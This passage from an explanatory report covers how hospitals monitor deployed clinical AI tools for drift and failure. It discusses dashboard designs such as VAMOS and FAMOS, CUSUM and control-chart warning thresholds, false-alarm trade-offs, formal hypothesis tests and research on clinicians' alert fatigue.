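Accuracy needs to be measured over a longer interval. At Michigan's rate of 41 sepsis cases per 1,000 visits, a hospital with 100 visits a day would have about four cases a day. On a day with exactly four cases, sensitivity can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so a daily graph would fluctuate widely even if the model had not changed. A month of data would include about 120 cases and give a much steadier figure.

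Stanford Health Care uses a framework, described in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), that divides monitoring into system integrity (whether the tool runs, and whether changes to other hospital systems have disrupted it), performance (whether it stays accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether clinicians and patients still benefit). These correspond roughly to what the informatics team, the clinical lead and the committee each want to know.

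Each tool's plan at Stanford specifies when staff will review a measure, who must act if it changes and how. These requirements are a good test of what belongs on a dashboard, because a measure that nobody reads or acts on takes up space. Keyes and colleagues also warn that conflicting definitions of success often coexist in a hospital. A single "health score" for each tool would look simple, but whoever chose the weights would have to settle those conflicts, and most readers would never know how.

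### How Vanderbilt designed VAMOS

Until recently, designers of these displays had little research to draw on. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) wrote that there was little to no research on the needs of people who monitor predictive models. Research on drug safety displays is not much more advanced. *Design Principles for Interactive Dashboards in Drug Safety Surveillance* (2026) reports that most of this work concerns technical implementation and that non-specialists have trouble navigating and interpreting the FDA's public dashboard of suspected drug reactions.

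*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to start from the users. It describes the design of VAMOS, the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System, which monitors AI tools across the medical centre.

Vanderbilt first assembled a team from several disciplines to plan how it would monitor and govern AI. The researchers then held nine participatory design sessions, in which clinicians, hospital leaders and technical experts developed early prototypes. Once there was a working version, the researchers held eight formative interviews to get reactions to it. They used rapid qualitative analysis, which is quicker than coding every line of a transcript, and revised the mock-ups. Finally, reviewers from several disciplines carried out a heuristic evaluation, when there were enough labels,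 menus and graphs to inspect.

The result has three main levels. A performance monitoring dashboard gives the overview. Below it are "accordion" summaries, rows that expand in place to show more information about one model. Each model also has its own page. A committee member can stop at the overview, while an analyst can go on to the model's page. When they discuss a problem, both see the same system and figures, which would be harder to guarantee with separate dashboards.

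In a talk reported in Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* (2026), Peter Embí, one of the researchers, said the measures include accuracy, drift, fairness and how staff respond to alerts. Vanderbilt can also set limits for performance and safety. He showed the example of Cornelius, the hospital's readmission model. Staff can open its current data and add measures to the default ones. If something is wrong, they may investigate the cause, notify the teams concerned, or update or pause the model.

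Salwei and colleagues also drew up general guidelines for displays that support monitoring throughout a model's life. They most stress the need to support leaders, clinical experts and technical staff who work in different parts of the organisation but have to respond to the same failing model. Rose told DiMe that a dashboard can work well while nobody acts on it, and that in many organisations nobody really owns the AI, because imaging, cardiology and IT each have a part of it. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust in England has met similar confusion over whether vendors, clinicians or IT teams should monitor a tool. Its radiologists helped the company Newton's Tree design FAMOS, a dashboard meant to give all three groups a shared view.

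When accuracy falls, the dashboard needs to record who noticed, who is investigating and what they have already ruled out, because people with different roles may open the same page on different days. An analyst may notice the fall, but a cardiologist has to judge whether it matters medically, and a committee chair has the authority to pause the tool. If the page has only a graph of accuracy, each of them starts from the beginning or assumes that someone else is dealing with the problem. Embí (2024) had this wider purpose in mind when he described VAMOS to a federal advisory committee as a "socio-technical system of processes and analytical dashboarding".

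### What a study at one hospital can establish

A design study like this can show what participants asked for, which parts of a prototype confused them and what the designers changed as a result. This evidence is useful, especially where little existed before. Salwei and colleagues conclude that VAMOS enables systematic and proactive monitoring, but interviews and inspections can't establish that. Showing that the display helps staff find faults sooner would require comparing how quickly they find faults with and without it.

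Eight interviews are enough to find common needs but too few to find rare ones. If a third of all users have some need, the chance that none of eight randomly chosen people has it is only about 4%. If one user in ten has it, the chance is 43%. The nine design sessions helped by bringing in more people. But the interviews were with key stakeholders, and a night nurse who uses the tool twice a month might not have been included. Embí and Rose, who co-wrote the paper, also help to run AI governance at Vanderbilt, so they know the work well but are not neutral judges of a system they wanted.

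Vanderbilt is also unusual in putting everything that contains AI through one governance process, and DiMe suggests that it may be one of the only institutions with such a complete view of its tools. An overview with one row per tool requires a list of the tools. A hospital where each department buys its own would have to make that list first, and a good inventory might matter much more there than the three-level layout.

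The VAMOS Collaborative could provide some of the missing evidence. Vanderbilt has licensed the platform out of the university as open-source software, now called Vigilant AI Monitoring Operations System. Early adopters are to run it and share what they learn. The health systems Embí listed include UCSF in San Francisco, OHSU in Oregon and Mass General Brigham in Boston. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, is helping with the technical standards. Embí called the current software "clearly at a 1.0 version".

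He gave Healthcare Innovation an example of what a network could do. If two hospitals run the same algorithm, the one with the larger Hispanic population may be the first to see a problem in that group and could warn the other. This works only if the hospitals calculate their figures the same way. If one calculated positive predictive value by hospital stay and the other by individual prediction, their figures could differ even if the algorithm performed the same at both. The collaborative is working on standard measures, and UCSF already offers its measure sets and specifications for AI monitoring on request.

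Using the layout at more sites will show whether people outside Vanderbilt can use it, but not whether it is better than another layout if every site uses the same one.

### A tool for model builders and a chart of patient flow

An earlier paper, *A Graphical Toolkit for Longitudinal Dataset Maintenance and Predictive Model Training*, describes mock-ups, based on a project in Rhode Island, of a system to build, launch and maintain hospital prediction models. The system was designed mainly for health informaticians, who would do most of the work. Chief information officers and "clinical and data stakeholders" would help choose the data and judge the results.

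The researchers tested the mock-ups on two people from each group. On average, participants completed 71% of the tasks without help. They had the most trouble finding the page that lists events, setting up the connection to other software and using the dashboard's graphs. Yet in the four of six sessions that produced a score, the mock-ups averaged 75.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with an average of 67.6 for prototypes of business software.

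People can rate a system as good and still fail to read its graphs. On a monitoring dashboard, a misread graph is a more serious fault than an awkward menu, because the reader may come away believing something false about a clinical tool. A better test than a satisfaction score would be to show people a screen and ask what has gone wrong and what they would do next.

Participants asked for better explanations of each section and for more sophisticated displays of performance than a summary score over time. Both requests are reasonable, but they would conflict on a single screen. VAMOS's expandable rows are one solution, since users can open the explanations and extra graphs only when they want them. Neither design makes clear what bedside clinicians should see, and the two clinical and data stakeholders in the Rhode Island test were researchers.

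*Dashboarding to Monitor Machine-Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (2024) criticises monitoring that concentrates on a model's outputs and their accuracy, because patients benefit only if staff act on the outputs. Its dashboard uses alluvial charts to connect the model's output with the care that follows and the patient's outcome. An alluvial chart has a column for each stage, and the width of the bands between columns shows how many patients go from one stage to the next.

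Suppose a model flags 200 patients a month for referral to a clinic. Staff open 160 of the alerts and make 90 referrals, and 40 patients attend. The hospital then changes its referral form, and referrals drop to 30. The model's inputs, scores and accuracy don't change, so graphs of them stay flat, but on the alluvial chart the band between opened alerts and referrals shrinks to a third of its width.

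A committee needs this display when a tool is accurate but nobody uses it. It shows where patients drop out of the process, but not why. Some referrals may be missing because of problems with the form, and others because doctors knew the patient already had an appointment and rightly decided not to refer them. The chart also has no time axis, so it needs an earlier month's chart beside it or a separate trend graph.

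### Twenty-eight measures on one screen

Hospitals have used general patient safety dashboards for much longer, and their experience isn't entirely encouraging. *An analysis of the structure and content of dashboards* examined the inpatient safety dashboards of ten hospitals or health systems. The dashboards had 28 measures on average, ranging from 7 to 84, and six had trend lines. Nine used colour to mark good or bad performance, but only seven had a legend explaining the colours, and only two defined all their measures.

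An AI monitoring dashboard could easily become more crowded than any in the review, the fullest of which had 84 measures. Mayo's radiology department has 17 algorithms of its own. Tracking run counts, failures, missing inputs, accuracy and use for each would take 85 measures, and dividing any of them by patient group would add more.

The review analysed what was on the screens, so it doesn't show how many measures a dashboard can display before people begin to miss things. A table of 84 measures may suit an analyst who works through it every quarter, but a committee with ten minutes to discuss it would probably miss the two rows that matter.

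The usual remedy is to put an overview before the detail, as VAMOS does. But a summary can hide a fault, as a single departmental total would have done at Mayo. Each tool's row in the overview should therefore name and reflect its most serious open problem. An average of the tool's measures could hide a failed data feed if the other four measures were normal.

Readers also need a baseline to compare each figure with, and the choice of baseline affects what they notice. Suppose a tool's sensitivity starts at 85% and falls by one percentage point a month, reaching 73% after a year. A display that compared each month only with the previous one would show a one-point fall each time, which would not look alarming. Comparing it with the hospital's own results at launch would show the full 12-point fall. The monthly comparison is still useful for spotting sudden changes, so it makes sense to show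 both comparisons.

Dashboards often use colour because people can scan it quickly. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation Methods for Dashboards in Health Care*, a review of published dashboards, 61 of 118 dashboards used it. But about one man in twelve of northern European descent has some difficulty telling red from green, and a printout for a committee may be in black and white. A symbol and a word such as "falling" or "no data" solve both problems.

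The meaning of a colour can also vary between displays, as it did among the ten safety dashboards. *Development and Performance of a Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a dashboard for planned operations with a page showing how accurate its model's predictions have been. Green bars on that page show correct predictions, yellow bars show overestimates of risk and red bars show underestimates. The scheme is sensible because the model's developers preferred overestimates to underestimates, but a manager used to yellow as a sign of worsening performance would misread it without a legend.

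Each graph needs to show the time of its latest data, because a graph that has stopped updating looks much like the graph of a stable tool. None of the ten safety dashboards updated more often than monthly, and eight updated quarterly or annually. That may be tolerable for infection rates, but on an AI monitoring dashboard that updates quarterly, a tool that stopped working the day after an update could appear healthy for three months. Accuracy graphs also need to show the date up to which outcomes are complete, because some predictions from the most recent weeks can't be checked yet.

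Dashboards should show the sample size next to every percentage, particularly where users can filter the results. The surgical dashboard lets users filter by week, location, department and type of procedure. A few filters could reduce the sample from thousands of operations to a dozen, and the bars alone would not show this.

### A fall from 85% to 70% on 20 cases

The design of one panel can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. A hospital uses a sepsis model that caught 85% of cases at launch, both overall and in patients on dialysis. Between January and March, 20 dialysis patients developed sepsis and the model caught 14 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. The dashboard turns a light red when sensitivity falls by more than ten percentage points, so the light for dialysis patients turns red.

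The model caught 14 of the 20 cases among dialysis patients, about three fewer than it would have caught at its old rate. Someone who sees only the light can't see how small that difference is, and may reasonably think that the model has stopped working for these patients. If its true sensitivity were still 85%, it would catch 14 or fewer out of 20 about 7% of the time, or roughly once in fifteen quarters. That is unusual for one group, but if the hospital watched ten separate groups of this size, there would be about an even chance that at least one did this badly in any quarter, even with nothing wrong.

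A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. For 14 cases caught out of 20, the exact binomial interval is 46% to 88%, which includes both the old 85% and a disastrous 50%. With 280 caught out of 400, the percentage and the red light would be the same, but the interval would be 65% to 74%, and chance would be a very poor explanation for the drop from 85%.

Hospital staff might respond to the red light by switching the model off for dialysis patients, which would lose its 14 correct alerts. Or they might ignore the light if earlier ones had turned out to be false alarms. If the light turned red only when chance was very unlikely to explain the fall, the panel would be green and would hide the six patients whose sepsis the model missed. How large a fall should trigger a warning is a separate statistical question, but one coloured light cannot show all this information,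 whatever the threshold.

A better panel would read something like this:

> Sepsis model, patients on dialysis, January to March
>
> ▼ Possible fall: caught 14 of 20 cases (70%). At the launch rate of 85%, we would expect about 17.
>
> Likely range for the true rate: 46% to 88%. There are too few cases to rule out chance.
>
> All other patients: caught 255 of 300 cases (85%). No change.
>
> Next step: clinical lead to read the 6 missed cases by 18 April.
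>
> Outcomes complete to 31 March. Latest data: today, 06:00.

The counts come before the interval because most readers will find "14 of 20" easier to judge than a range of percentages. A horizontal bar from 46% to 88%, with a mark at 85%, would show the same thing at a glance. The line about other patients rules out a general failure of the model, which would need a much faster response.

At 20 cases a quarter, the hospital would need fifteen months to collect 100, and it shouldn't wait that long to find out whether the model is failing these patients. Five similar hospitals could reach 100 pooled cases in one quarter if they ran the same version of the model at comparable thresholds, which is a good argument for a network like VAMOS. In the meantime, one doctor could read the six records in an afternoon. She may find that four of the six patients had their blood tests at an outside laboratory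 whose results reach the model late. That would be a fault in the data feed, which the informatics team could fix without further statistics. If the six have nothing in common, chance becomes a more plausible explanation, and the group stays on the list for the next quarter.

The other users need less. The committee's overview can have one line for the sepsis model, giving its status as "possible fall in one patient group, under review" and the clinical lead's name. The informatics team needs to see the model's inputs for dialysis patients separately from those for other patients.

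It is harder to decide whether to tell the nurses before the review is finished. A note beside each dialysis patient's score, warning that a low score may be less reliable than usual, could prompt them to look more closely at someone the model has missed. Posting the note for one group in one quarter would do little harm. With ten groups, though, the hospital would post such a note about every second quarter by chance alone, and nurses would learn to ignore it. It is probably better to wait if the clinical lead can read the six records within days, but if the review is likely to take months, the nurses should have the note now.

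## When a change should trigger a warning

An AI tool's figures change from week to week even when it is working properly, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding which changes should trigger a warning. Staff will spend their time investigating random variation if the rule is too loose, and will learn of real faults months late if it is too strict.

### Ordinary variation and control charts

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* borrows two terms from hospital quality work. Common-cause variation is the predictable, unavoidable variation in a system that is working normally. If a vendor says a model's blood pressure predictions will be within 5 mmHg of the true value 95% of the time, the other 5% are common-cause errors. Special-cause variation comes from an unexpected change, such as a new treatment guideline that alters how patients' drugs relate to their later blood pressure.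 Both can lower measured accuracy, but only special-cause variation should trigger a warning.

Control charts, such as those Mayo uses for run counts, mark a measure's normal range with two control limits. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, usually has limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Suppose a chest X-ray tool reports a certain finding in 10% of scans, and the hospital takes 400 scans a week. The average is 40 positive results a week with a standard deviation of 6, so the limits are 22 and 58. When nothing is wrong, a chart like this gives a false alarm in about 0.27% of weeks, or about once every seven years.

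If the rate jumped to 18%, the weekly count would average 72, and the chart would almost certainly give a warning in the first week. If the rate rose to only 12.5%, the count would average 50 and have about a one in ten chance of passing 58 in any week, so a warning would take ten weeks on average. The chart compares each week with the limits separately, so even nine slightly high weeks in a row would not trigger a warning.

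The limits also depend on what the hospital treats as normal. *State of the AI* explains that Mayo's radiology team sets the limits for run counts from earlier calendar years, and the limits for scanner settings and patient characteristics from the data used in development. The team also gets a warning when a new category appears, such as an unfamiliar scanner model. Detecting one requires no statistics. For a finding like pneumonia, fixed limits could produce a false alarm every winter. The hospital can instead predict each week's count from the season and chart the difference between the predicted and actual counts.

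### How a CUSUM chart accumulates evidence

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total of the evidence that a rate has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* applies it to radiology data because methods that compare one window of time with another tend to miss small, gradual shifts. After each output from the tool, the hospital updates the total:

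S = max(0, S + W), where W = y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

- S is the running total, which starts at 0. The S on the right is the total before the latest output.
- W is the weight of the latest output.
- y is 1 if that output is positive and 0 if it is negative.
- p is the probability of a positive output for this patient if nothing has changed.
- R is the change the hospital wants to detect, as a multiple of the odds of a positive output.
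- ln is the natural logarithm, and max(0, …) means that S goes back to 0 whenever it would become negative.

*Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives this form of the weight for monitoring surgery, where y is 1 if the patient dies. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, describe R = 2 as a common choice.

With p = 0.1 and R = 2, the chart is designed to detect a rise in the rate from 10% to about 18%, which doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9. Here 1 − p + Rp is 1.1, and its logarithm is 0.095. A positive output therefore adds 0.693 − 0.095, or about 0.60, and a negative one subtracts about 0.10. If the first output is negative, S stays at 0. A positive one then raises it to 0.6, two more negatives lower it to 0.4, and another positive brings it to 1.0. At the normal rate there are on average nine negatives for each positive, and they subtract more than the positive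 adds, so S keeps returning to 0. At 18% there are only four or five, which subtract less than the positive adds, so S tends to rise.

The chart can allow for a change in who is being scanned, because p can differ between patients. A positive result adds 0.67 if the patient's expected probability is 2%, but only 0.36 if it is 40%, so a week with many older patients need not look like a fault.

The hospital gets a warning when S passes a control limit. For a 10% rate, Steiner and Woodall use a limit of 3.4, which gives a false alarm about once in 1,300 patients. Six positives in a row would raise S from 0 to 3.59, past the limit. If the rate really rose to 18%, S would take roughly 90 patients on average to cross the limit. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* calls these two figures the in-control and out-of-control average run lengths. A hospital wants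 the in-control run length to be long and the out-of-control one to be short. Raising the limit by 0.7 would roughly double the in-control run length and add only about 20 patients to the out-of-control one, so for a change this large, the hospital can have fewer false alarms with a fairly short added delay.

Small changes are harder to detect. When Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise from 10% to 12.5%, only 12% of the charts were above the limit 100 patients later. The weights for R = 2 make S tend to climb only if the true rate is above 13.75%, so at 12.5% it still drifts back towards 0. An R of about 1.3 suits this change better, but it raised the share of charts above the limit only to 15%, because 100 patients would include just two or three extra events.

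Because S never goes below 0, two years of good results from an AI tool don't hide a fault that began this week. The variable life-adjusted display, an older chart for surgeons, has no such floor. It adds up expected minus observed deaths, so later deaths must cancel out a surgeon's good record before the chart shows a problem. In a simulation with six deaths in a row after 93 ordinary patients, every CUSUM chart was above its limit immediately afterwards, compared with 32% of the older charts.

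To detect falls as well as rises, the hospital runs a second total with R = 0.5. Each negative output adds only 0.05 to this total when p is 0.1. If the limit is 3.4, a tool that stopped reporting a finding would produce 67 negatives in a row before the chart gave a warning.

Clinicians find it hard to choose a limit using the average run length, which is the average number of patients before a false alarm. When that average is 1,300, about half of all false alarms come within the first 900 patients. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, start instead from the chance of a false alarm over a fixed number of patients. They simulate 100,000 sequences in which nothing is wrong, record the highest total in each, and set the limit so that only a share the hospital accepts, such as 5%, exceed it.

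The method fails when there are very few patients. For a hospital with seven low-risk patients a year, the limit was 0, so the chart gave a warning for every patient. Most charts for small hospitals also failed to detect real deteriorations within the year. A rarely used AI tool would have the same problem.

### The FAMOS study

FAMOS, the dashboard that radiologists in Leeds helped Newton's Tree to design, uses CUSUM charts to monitor imaging tools without ground truth. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues ran it at two NHS trusts with two commercial products that check chest X-rays for abnormalities. The study simulated clinical use with old X-rays, 898 at the first trust and 564 at the second, and no patient's care depended on the results. Only summary figures left each trust, and they appeared on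 the central dashboard after an average of 20 seconds.

The first check looked for unusual images. An image model converted each X-ray into a set of numbers, and the platform measured how far each image was from the average. At the first trust it flagged 78 of the 898 images. The count alone is not very informative, because the researchers set the threshold to flag somewhat under 10% of the images even if all were ordinary. The reasons are more informative, and included poor positioning (43 images), implants or devices (16) and artefacts (12). However, the breakdown covers 66 images, and the paper doesn't explain the other 12 or report how common the same problems were among the 820 images that were not flagged. A hospital could make better use of the method by fixing the threshold on one month's images and watching whether the flagged share rises later.

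The researchers ran separate CUSUM charts for each finding in the products' outputs, with R = 2 for rises and R = 0.5 for falls. They estimated p from the patient's age and sex. Four charts crossed their limits. One product began to report more diffuse upper airspace opacity, less calcification of the aortic arch and fewer unfolded aortas, and the other began to report more masses in the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. Neither vendor updated its software during the study, so a real cause would have to be in the images or the patients.

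All four signals could also have occurred by chance. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. If each product had 20 findings, and each finding had one chart for rises and one for falls, there would be 80 charts and an average of four false signals. The study had no ground truth, which might have shown whether the signals were real.

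The third check was how often people agreed with the AI. At each trust, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. They could accept the AI's output only if they agreed with every finding. At the first trust, agreement stayed at about 72%. At the second, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% with each session, which would take agreement from about 70% to 82% over nine further sessions. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds runs from about 1% to 15% per session, so the size of the trend is very uncertain.

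Rising agreement could reflect automation bias, or readers learning when the product was right. Without ground truth, the study can't show which. The trusts also differed in both staff and scheduling. The first used experienced reporting radiographers in dedicated sessions, while the second used senior trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical and on-call work.

The researchers also plotted a running total for each of the eight readers, and none crossed its limits. At the second trust, one reader's total rose towards the upper limit while another's fell. A dashboard that relied on these charts would not have warned of the trend that the statistical model found. The charts' design may be one reason. Each chart adds up the differences between actual and expected agreement, with no floor at 0, and has curved limits. Steiner and Woodall criticise a similar design for monitoring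 surgeons because its widening limits make it poor at detecting changes that begin later.

Luis and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring is feasible. Their study supports that conclusion only in that the platform ran at two trusts and produced the charts. It provides no estimate of how many faults the platform would catch, because nobody planted known faults for it to find. The image and output results come from only one trust, because the platform kept raw data for just 30 days and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

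### Eighty-three false warnings a year

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up across a hospital. Suppose a hospital checks eight measures for each of its 20 AI tools every week. That makes 160 checks a week, or 8,320 a year. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the hospital will get about 83 false warnings a year. If the measures vary independently, the chance of at least one false warning in any given week is 80%.

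Suppose that six real faults occur during the year and the monitoring detects 80% of them, or 4.8 on average. The hospital gets about 88 warnings, of which about one in 18 is true, a positive predictive value of 5%. That is lower than the 13% that Wong and colleagues found for the second version of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. The value is low even though each check is right 99% of the time when nothing is wrong, because, as with testing for a rare disease, there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a true one.

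At two hours each, false warnings would take up about four working weeks of an analyst's time a year. The greater danger is that alert fatigue could lead the analyst to dismiss the five warnings that matter.

### What the remedies cost in delay

There are several ways to reduce the 83. The percentages below are the best case, in which the hospital still detects 4.8 faults a year.

| Rule | False warnings a year | Share of warnings that are true | Cost in delay |
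| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight measures a tool, weekly, 1% false-alarm rate | 83 | 5% | Up to a week until the next check |
| Three measures a tool | 31 | 13% | Faults that affect only the other five appear later or never |
| Monthly checks | 19 | 20% | Up to a month until the next check |
| A grouped warning, only when two of a tool's measures cross in the same week | 3 | 63% | Faults that affect one measure give no warning |
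| 1% for the four most dangerous tools, 0.1% for the rest | 23 | 17% | Slower detection for the other 16 tools |

Reducing the number of measures works best when the hospital knows which errors matter most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, suggest choosing measures according to the harm each kind of error does. For a sepsis model, they would prioritise missed cases because delayed treatment can kill. But the measures that give early signs of a fault are often different from those that track important outcomes. At Mayo, the missing troponin results showed up in the inputs long before anyone could have measured their effect on accuracy. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have fewer false warnings, but it would have missed the earliest evidence of that fault.

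Monthly checks are reasonable for accuracy, which takes a month of cases to measure, but too slow for a tool that can stop running overnight. Mayo's team uses daily automatic emails about technical failures, weekly reviews of use and drift, and a full yearly review of each algorithm.

Grouping has the best figure in the table, but that figure assumes that a tool's eight measures vary independently, so that two rarely cross their limits in the same week by chance. This assumption often fails. A busy holiday weekend, for example, could shift several measures at once, which would lead to more than three false warnings. A safer form of grouping puts related warnings in one message without suppressing any. If a laboratory feed fails and affects five tools, the informatics team needs one message about the feed that lists the five tools. This causes no delay if the first warning goes out immediately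 and later ones are added to it. A weekly summary of all warnings would also reduce interruptions, but a serious fault could go unreported for six days.

A stricter threshold delays the detection of small faults more than large ones. On the usual bell-curve assumption, a persistent fault with an 80% chance of crossing the 1% limit each week has about a 53% chance of crossing a 0.1% limit, so the average wait rises from 1.25 weeks to 1.9. The stricter limit adds less than five days to the wait and produces a tenth of the false alarms. But a smaller fault, with a 20% weekly chance of crossing the 1% limit, would have only about a 5% chance of crossing the 0.1% limit, and the average wait would grow from five weeks to more than four months.

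The best argument for setting warning thresholds by possible harm is that catching a small error in a sepsis model may be worth many false alarms, while catching the same error in a tool that sharpens images may not. But the hospital then has to rank its tools by possible harm, and it will be slow to notice a fault in any tool it wrongly ranks as harmless.

Roy and colleagues measured the trade-off between false alarms and late or missed detections in a simulation of 48 changes in the gap between patient groups. Doubling the CUSUM limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11. The average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring periods, and the number of changes detected fell only from 41 to 38. The higher limit looks worthwhile, but the data were synthetic, and a limit tuned on one simulated population did not work reliably on another. Hospitals would be unwise to copy each other's limits without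 testing them on their own data.

England has long used a strict warning threshold for hospital deaths, though not for AI. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that runs monthly charts for 122 diagnoses and procedures at all acute non-specialist NHS trusts. The limit is set so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over twelve months. With 154 trusts, there could be up to 18,788 charts and about 19 false alarms a year. The system produced about 90 alerts a year between 2007 and 2016, so chance could explain roughly a fifth of them at most. Imperial College London, which runs the system, did not send trusts repeat alerts within nine months or alerts with fewer than five expected deaths.

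Trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of the alerts that the national regulator pursued between 2011 and 2013. In 25%, they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. The 69% is not the share of true alarms, because a thorough review of almost any ward's records might find something to improve, and the study has no comparison group without alerts.

The delays are more directly useful to designers of AI monitoring. The median time from a chart crossing its limit to the letter reaching the trust was 15 weeks, and investigations that included a review of patients' notes took a median of a year. Sending the letter faster could have saved three months, whereas a better chart might have saved only a few weeks. The investigations also took far longer than the 30 days for which FAMOS kept its raw data. A hospital should keep the data behind a warning at least until the investigation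 closes.

### The case for formal hypothesis tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should treat each monitoring question as a formal hypothesis test, with error rates stated in advance. It also argues that most current monitoring is manual, sporadic and reactive, and cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

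For accuracy, the hospital first chooses a margin τ, the largest fall it will tolerate. If M₀ is the tool's performance at launch and M₁ its performance now, the test compares two hypotheses:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

The hospital calculates a test statistic from the two sets of data and rejects H₀ if the statistic exceeds a critical value. It chooses that value so that the probability of a false alarm is, say, 5%. Separate tests can show whether the inputs have changed or whether errors have become concentrated in one patient group.

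The margin is the most useful part of the proposal, because the hospital must decide how large a fall matters before anyone sees the results. With enough patients, a test without a margin would warn of a fall of half a percentage point. Fixed error rates also let a regulator or another analyst repeat the test and get the same answer. Dolin and colleagues argue that the main alternatives lack some of these advantages. Continual learning, which keeps updating the model, needs a steady supply of correct answers and makes it hard to establish which version made an error. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that something has changed, but it depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can rarely justify.

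However, formal tests need a lot of ground truth, and they need more when a margin is added. Suppose a sepsis model caught 85% of cases at launch and now catches 70%. Taking the launch figure as exact, a test with no margin and a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 42 sepsis cases for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With a margin of five percentage points, it would need about 110. A hospital with four sepsis cases a day would have that many within a month, but collecting them from the dialysis patients in the earlier example, who have 20 cases a quarter, would take more than 16 months. Dolin and colleagues recognise the shortage and suggest choosing which cases to label so that each provides more information, but they describe this as an open research problem.

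The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, but hourly scores for the same patient are not. A test that counted 24 of these scores as separate cases would give far too many false alarms. Tests on complex data such as images may also need very large samples to detect a change.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that ran a 5% test on fresh data every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if it tracked only one measure and nothing was wrong. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control false alarms across many tests over time. These would help with the 83 false warnings, but they generally require more evidence from each test, which again delays warnings.

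Dolin and colleagues class control charts as heuristics, meaning practical methods without formal guarantees. That seems too harsh for a CUSUM chart whose limit is set by simulation, as Hubig and colleagues propose. If the assumptions hold, the chart's false-alarm probability over the whole monitoring period is known. Steiner and Woodall also cite a proof that CUSUM weights give the fastest average detection of the chosen change when all patients have the same risk. A CUSUM chart is better for a stream of outputs where a fault could begin on any day, while a test with a margin is better for a scheduled review, when the clinical lead has three months of confirmed outcomes and must decide whether the tool is still good enough.

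## Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many, most of them unhelpful. Nurses who are used to clicking past patient alerts may also click past a warning that the AI tool that produces those alerts has failed. Most of the research is on patient alerts and reminders, so designers of warnings about the AI tools themselves have to extrapolate from it.

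### Alarms, workload and sensible dismissals

Alarm fatigue is a similar decline in response to the sounds of devices such as heart monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerting from monitors that patients wear, and 30 found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored the alarms, and some switched them off because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. False alarms and false on-screen alerts can both wear staff down, but the two need different designs because an alarm sounds for everyone nearby, whereas an on-screen alert usually interrupts one person during a task and needs a click.

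A heavy workload can also make people skip alerts, even if they receive only a few good ones. But a clinician may be right to dismiss an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors dismissed it without following its advice 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%). In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Choosing a reason from a list doesn't prove that the doctor followed through, but repeating a blood pressure reading before changing a prescription is good practice.

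Clinicians are right to dismiss other alerts because of how those alerts work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. Pharmacists must do part of this work first, so a doctor who opens the process too early gets an alert about work that isn't ready for her.

### Overload, distrust and habituation

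There are three main explanations of alert fatigue, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | People get more alerts than they have time to weigh | Response falls as alerts per visit rise, and recovers when they fall |
| Learned distrust | People learn that an alert is usually wrong | Response follows the alert's past accuracy, even if it is rare |
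| Habituation | People stop noticing a familiar message | Response falls with each exposure, even if the alert is accurate |

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined whether overload or habituation better explains alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and none of the drug alerts.

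Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. A clinician who gets three reminders a visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 60 per 100 visits. If a fourth reminder lowered her acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, she would accept 56, four fewer than before.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to whether they accepted reminders, which is good evidence that alert fatigue isn't only the result of a busy schedule. But clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, and that doesn't fit a simple overload theory. The study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways, so it can't show that removing a reminder would raise acceptance of the rest.

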